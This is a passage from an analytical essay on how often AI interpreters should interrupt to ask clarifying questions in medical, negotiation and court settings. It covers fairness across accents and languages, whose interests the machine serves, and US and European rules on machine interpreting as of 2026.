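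Fantinuoli replies that agency can be defined by what a system does, without claiming that it has intentions or is conscious. The definition requires a system to be interactive, autonomous and adaptable. An interactive system affects the people around it and responds to them. An autonomous one can act unprompted, for example by asking a question. An adaptable one changes its behaviour when conditions change, for instance by asking more often when the room gets noisy. Fantinuoli offers this as a target and says that present systems meet it only partly. Under this definition, the system doesn't need a body, but it does need more information than words alone.

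What we call the machine matters less than the practical points on both sides. A patient who hears "quince" will take fifteen milligrams, and a machine without a camera will miss the doctor turning away towards the keyboard. Neither definition captures the difference in accountability well. A human interpreter can explain a choice afterwards and take the blame for it, but when a machine makes the choice, the blame has to go to the vendor or the hospital, and somebody has to have agreed on that beforehand.

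This may be why people would accept some things from a human interpreter but not from a machine. Sperber and colleagues raise the possibility that most users want silent correction of small slips only from a person, or want a machine to show its corrections on a screen. They leave the question open and have no user study on it. If so, a machine couldn't silently correct small slips as a person can, and would have to flag problems and ask questions more often. But some people may find it easier to repeat themselves to a device that isn't judging them.

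### Embarrassment and exposure

Suppose a patient tells the doctor in a low voice that she has stopped taking her HIV medicine. Her sister, sitting by the door, speaks no English and hasn't caught the words. If the machine now checks the name of the medicine aloud in the patient's language, the sister hears it, and the question has done harm even if it was accurate and brief.

The machine could put the question on the patient's screen or in an earpiece instead. It would still have to tell the doctor that it was checking a word, but it wouldn't have to say which one. The wording should also place the fault with the machine, as in "The interpreter did not hear the name," because a patient who hears "Please speak clearly" will think the fault is hers.

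Slips of temper need different handling. Sperber and colleagues note that human interpreters may tone down a rude remark that the speaker immediately regrets, but must translate deliberate rudeness unchanged. A machine that asked "Did you mean to call him a liar?" would make the moment worse. In consecutive mode, the machine can wait a second or two for the speaker to take the remark back, and translate it if they don't.

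### Deliberate vagueness

In a negotiation, a supplier may say, "We could look at the price again." This may be an offer or a way to keep the other side talking. If the machine asked the supplier whether this meant a lower price, the supplier would have to reveal a position, or refuse to, in front of the buyer. Fantinuoli warns against too much adaptation in diplomatic and strategic talk, and the machine's question would be an example.

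The machine doesn't need to clarify the supplier's sentence. Most languages have a way to say that one could look at a price again, so the machine can keep the vagueness and move on. It should ask when it can't tell whether the supplier said "fifteen" or "fifty" percent, because no negotiator gains from an interpreter's mishearing.

The hard cases arise when the other language requires a detail that the speaker left out. The machine can often choose wording that commits the speaker to as little as possible. If no suitable wording exists, it can ask on the speaker's own screen, while the other side sees only that the interpreter is checking something. That notice still gives the other side a hint, and the pause gives the speaker extra time to think, so negotiators may reasonably want fewer questions than a doctor would.

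### Testimony

A question can change what a witness says next. If a machine is uncertain about a verb and asks "Did he push you or hit you?", the witness may choose one of those answers and leave out a third. The interruption also gives the witness time to reconsider, and it may unsettle a frightened one. CEPEJ points out that silence or apparent inconsistency in a vulnerable person's account may come from stress rather than evasion. Since CEPEJ wants unclear testimony clarified on the record, the machine shouldn't question the witness on its own. It should report to the judge that the verb was unclear and let the judge ask. Before that, it could process the recording again or play it to a human interpreter, neither of which requires anything of the witness.

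Staying silent could be worse for the evidence than interrupting. Foley's *Embracing AI in Regulated Industries Without Compromising Meaningful Access* cites a 2024 study of a speech recogniser used by more than 50,000 clinicians. About 1 percent of its transcriptions contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had said, and 38 percent of these inventions could have caused harmful misunderstandings. A court that hears an invented sentence in a fluent voice needs the original recording to discover the error. CEPEJ gives priority to trained and experienced interpreters for vulnerable witnesses, which is good advice to follow because machines have trouble with hesitant speech.

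### Accents and badly served languages

A machine interpreter that interrupts whenever it is uncertain will most often interrupt the people whose speech it recognises worst. Suppose two patients each mention 40 important details. The machine flags two of the first patient's details and twelve of the second's, because it handles her accent badly, and it has got four of those twelve wrong. At ten seconds a question, the first patient loses 20 seconds and the second loses two minutes. The second patient also has to repeat herself twelve times in front of a doctor, who may start to think she is hard to understand. If the machine recognises the doctor's English well, the patient will do nearly all the repeating.

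Equal treatment here has to mean an equal chance that the doctor ends up with the right information, even if that takes more questions for some patients. A limit of two questions per patient would only look fair, because it could catch at most two of the second patient's four errors and would leave her less safe.

Counting interruptions can also hide the worst case. If the machine's confidence scores are too high for some accent, it won't flag doses it should check, and patients with that accent will seem well served because they hear few questions. The error detector that marked almost nothing in Hebrew had this fault, and Google Translate made harmful errors far more often in Burmese than in Spanish. A developer who calibrates a machine on Spanish and ships it in Burmese should expect more errors and fewer warnings.

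This objection therefore has only a partial answer. Developers can calibrate the machine separately for each language, and for each accent where they have enough recordings. After two or three failed questions, the machine should stop asking and call a human interpreter, so that the patient doesn't have to make up for its weakness. For some languages, the clinic should book a human interpreter from the start.

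### Whom does the machine serve?

The hospital usually buys the machine and the doctor switches it on. The patient may first learn of it when it starts speaking, but is the one who would take the wrong dose if it made a mistake.

This affects how many questions the buyer will want. In the previous section's invented comparison, questions added 200 seconds to each visit with System A and 10 seconds with System B. For a clinic with 30 such visits a day, questions would take 100 minutes with System A and five minutes with System B. The clinic would see the 100 minutes on its schedule every day, but it may never hear about the errors that System A would have prevented, because a patient who takes the wrong dose at home has no way to know that the interpreter was to blame.

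A hospital that pays for the machine should have a say over its cost and languages, but not over which side gets accurate translation. One test is to compare how often the machine flags harmful translation errors in each direction. If it flags 80 percent of those in the doctor's speech but only 30 percent of those in the patient's, it mainly serves the doctor, regardless of the contract.

Model developers also publish documents on whose wishes their systems should follow. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes the values and behaviour the company intends for its Claude models. *The Moral Education of an Alien Mind* (2026), by the law scholar Alan Rozenshtein, sets out the constitution's order of authority, which puts Anthropic first, then "operators", the businesses that build products on Claude, and then end users. In a clinic, the hospital would be the operator. If the doctor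 and the patient both count as users, that ranking doesn't decide between them. If only the doctor counts as a user, because the account is the doctor's, the patient has no place in the order.

The constitution's standard of honesty is more useful here. Anthropic wants Claude to avoid deceptive actions while it helps the people it works with "or on behalf of", and the patient belongs to one group or the other. *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a passage that sets a standard of honesty well above what many people expect of each other, with white lies that smooth over social situations as an example of what people usually allow. If the machine confidently says "quince" when it is only 55 percent certain, that is rather like a white lie, because it keeps the visit pleasant by giving the patient a false idea of how certain the translation is. Translating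 a speaker's lie is different, because the machine is accurately reporting what the speaker said.

On this reading, if a hurried doctor told a Claude-based interpreter to stop asking questions, it could comply during small talk. But if it was unsure of a dose, it would at least have to tell both people that it had not been able to check the number.

A hospital shouldn't treat this as a guarantee. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's behaviour may not always match the document, which it wrote for its general-access models. Some of its specialised models do not fully fit the document, so a model built only for interpreting might not either.

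### The law at the end of 2026

In American health care, the main rules come from Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which bans discrimination in health programmes. eCFR's *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency* requires a hospital covered by the Act to offer a free, qualified interpreter whenever interpretation is required, though the patient may decline. eCFR's *Definitions* describes a qualified interpreter as one who has demonstrated proficiency in both languages, interprets without changes, omissions or additions, and follows generally accepted interpreter ethics.

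In a law firm's analysis, *AI In Healthcare Translation And Interpretive Services*, Nguyen (2026) concludes that these rules neither clearly include nor exclude AI. A machine that never asks would struggle to meet the definition in any case, because its wrong guesses change what the doctor said and, under the profession's ethics, an interpreter who hasn't understood should ask.

A separate clause on machine translation requires a qualified human translator to review the result if accuracy is essential, if the text is critical to the patient's rights or care, or if the language is technical. A prescription easily qualifies. But the regulation defines machine translation as "text-based", sometimes with audio input or output. That fits a system that chains speech recognition, text translation and a synthetic voice. A single model that turns speech directly into speech may fall outside the definition,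 although the patient hears the same thing. Nguyen reads the clause as covering interpreting too. If that is right, clinics have a practical problem, because reviewing a live sentence before the patient hears it means stopping the conversation.

Federal rules require little disclosure. Nguyen reports that in 2024 the US health department decided not to require hospitals to tell patients when they use machine translation. Later that year, a letter from the department's civil rights office, *Language Access Provisions of the Final Rule Implementing Section 1557* (2024), advised hospitals to warn patients that a machine-translated document may contain errors if human review isn't required. The letter, which is not binding, also accepts that an ambulance crew may use machine translation while someone finds an interpreter, as long as a qualified translator checks the translation as soon as practicable.

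Texas and California go further. According to Nguyen, Texas requires disclosure when AI is used in health care, and California requires a disclaimer on AI communications that no human has reviewed. A California bill, AB 1242, would have excluded unreviewed AI from the definition of a qualified interpreter, but a committee held it back on August 13, 2026, according to CalMatters' *AB 1242*.

These notices tell the patient that a machine is involved or that it can make mistakes, but none requires the machine to flag uncertainty about this dose.

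Patients whose languages the machine handles badly also lost some legal protection in 2026. The National Health Law Program wrote in an explainer updated in December 2025 that both Section 1557 and HHS's rules under Title VI, an older civil rights law, banned unintentional discrimination against people with limited English. On July 23, 2026, HHS removed liability for unequal effects from its Title VI rules. A hospital no longer breaks those rules just because its interpreter fails Burmese speakers more often than Spanish speakers, though HHS may still treat the gap as evidence of intent. The Section 1557 duty to take reasonable steps to give "each individual" meaningful access is separate. A court struck down other parts of the Section 1557 regulation in October 2025, but a notice in the Federal Register (2026) confirmed in June that the rest remained in force.

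Under guideline 14 of the CEPEJ document, European judicial authorities should use automated systems transparently, with human oversight and ways to verify or correct the output where necessary. They should be particularly careful with spoken exchanges, where meaning may depend on context, ambiguity or the speaker's intent. The guideline does not explicitly require the system to disclose uncertainty. Still, a judge can hardly correct a translation without knowing that it needs correcting, so a court that takes the guideline seriously has good reason to buy a system that flags uncertainty or asks for clarification.

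### Who should set the policy?

The law leaves most of the decision open, and there are four obvious ways to make it. One is for the developer to ship defaults for each setting, such as frequent questions in clinics, reports to the judge in courts and very few interruptions at conferences. Fantinuoli supports the general idea, suggesting that medical consultations may need stronger error management than large conferences. Defaults take no effort from users, but the developer doesn't know that a particular clinic mostly treats patients with insulin pumps, or that a business meeting is about to turn to a recall of faulty brakes.

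The people in the conversation could also agree on a policy at the start. The SAFE AI Task Force's principles, as Foley reports them, call for opt-in consent wherever possible, and give people the right to know that they are dealing with AI and to request a qualified human. But agreement at the start is a weak way to decide the policy, because a patient in pain will agree to almost anything, and if the machine translates the request for consent, the patient may be agreeing to something else. The clinic should request consent with a recording in the patient's language that a human translator has checked.

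Giving the patient and the doctor a control each would let them adjust how often the machine interrupts as they talk. The patient could press a button to have the last sentence checked, and the doctor could ask for fewer questions while taking a routine history. This only works if neither can switch off the other's protection, so either should be able to ask for more checking, but requests for less should apply only to details where a mistake can't do much harm. The controls don't help with errors that nobody notices.

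The institution is best placed to set a minimum standard. It can require the machine to confirm doses and consent, train staff to recognise when to switch to a human, and keep auditable records. But the institution also saves time when the machine asks fewer questions, and it may not see what goes wrong. Foley quotes the legal expert Cristina Llop, who reviewed live AI-assisted translations at legal aid centres and found what she calls "parallel conversations". In some, the translation dropped a detail such as "I never received the notice", the staff gave advice that didn't fit, and the client left thinking the problem was solved. If managers had asked, both sides would have said the conversation went well.

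So the institution should set the minimum, but others should help check it. Bilingual reviewers who don't answer to the department that benefits from the time saved should listen to a sample of conversations in every language and publish their findings. Foley, who works for a language services company and so has a stake in human review, wants buyers and vendors to share responsibility for the outcome. With a minimum in place, the developer's defaults can cover ordinary cases, the opening recording can explain them, and the doctor and patient can ask for more checking.
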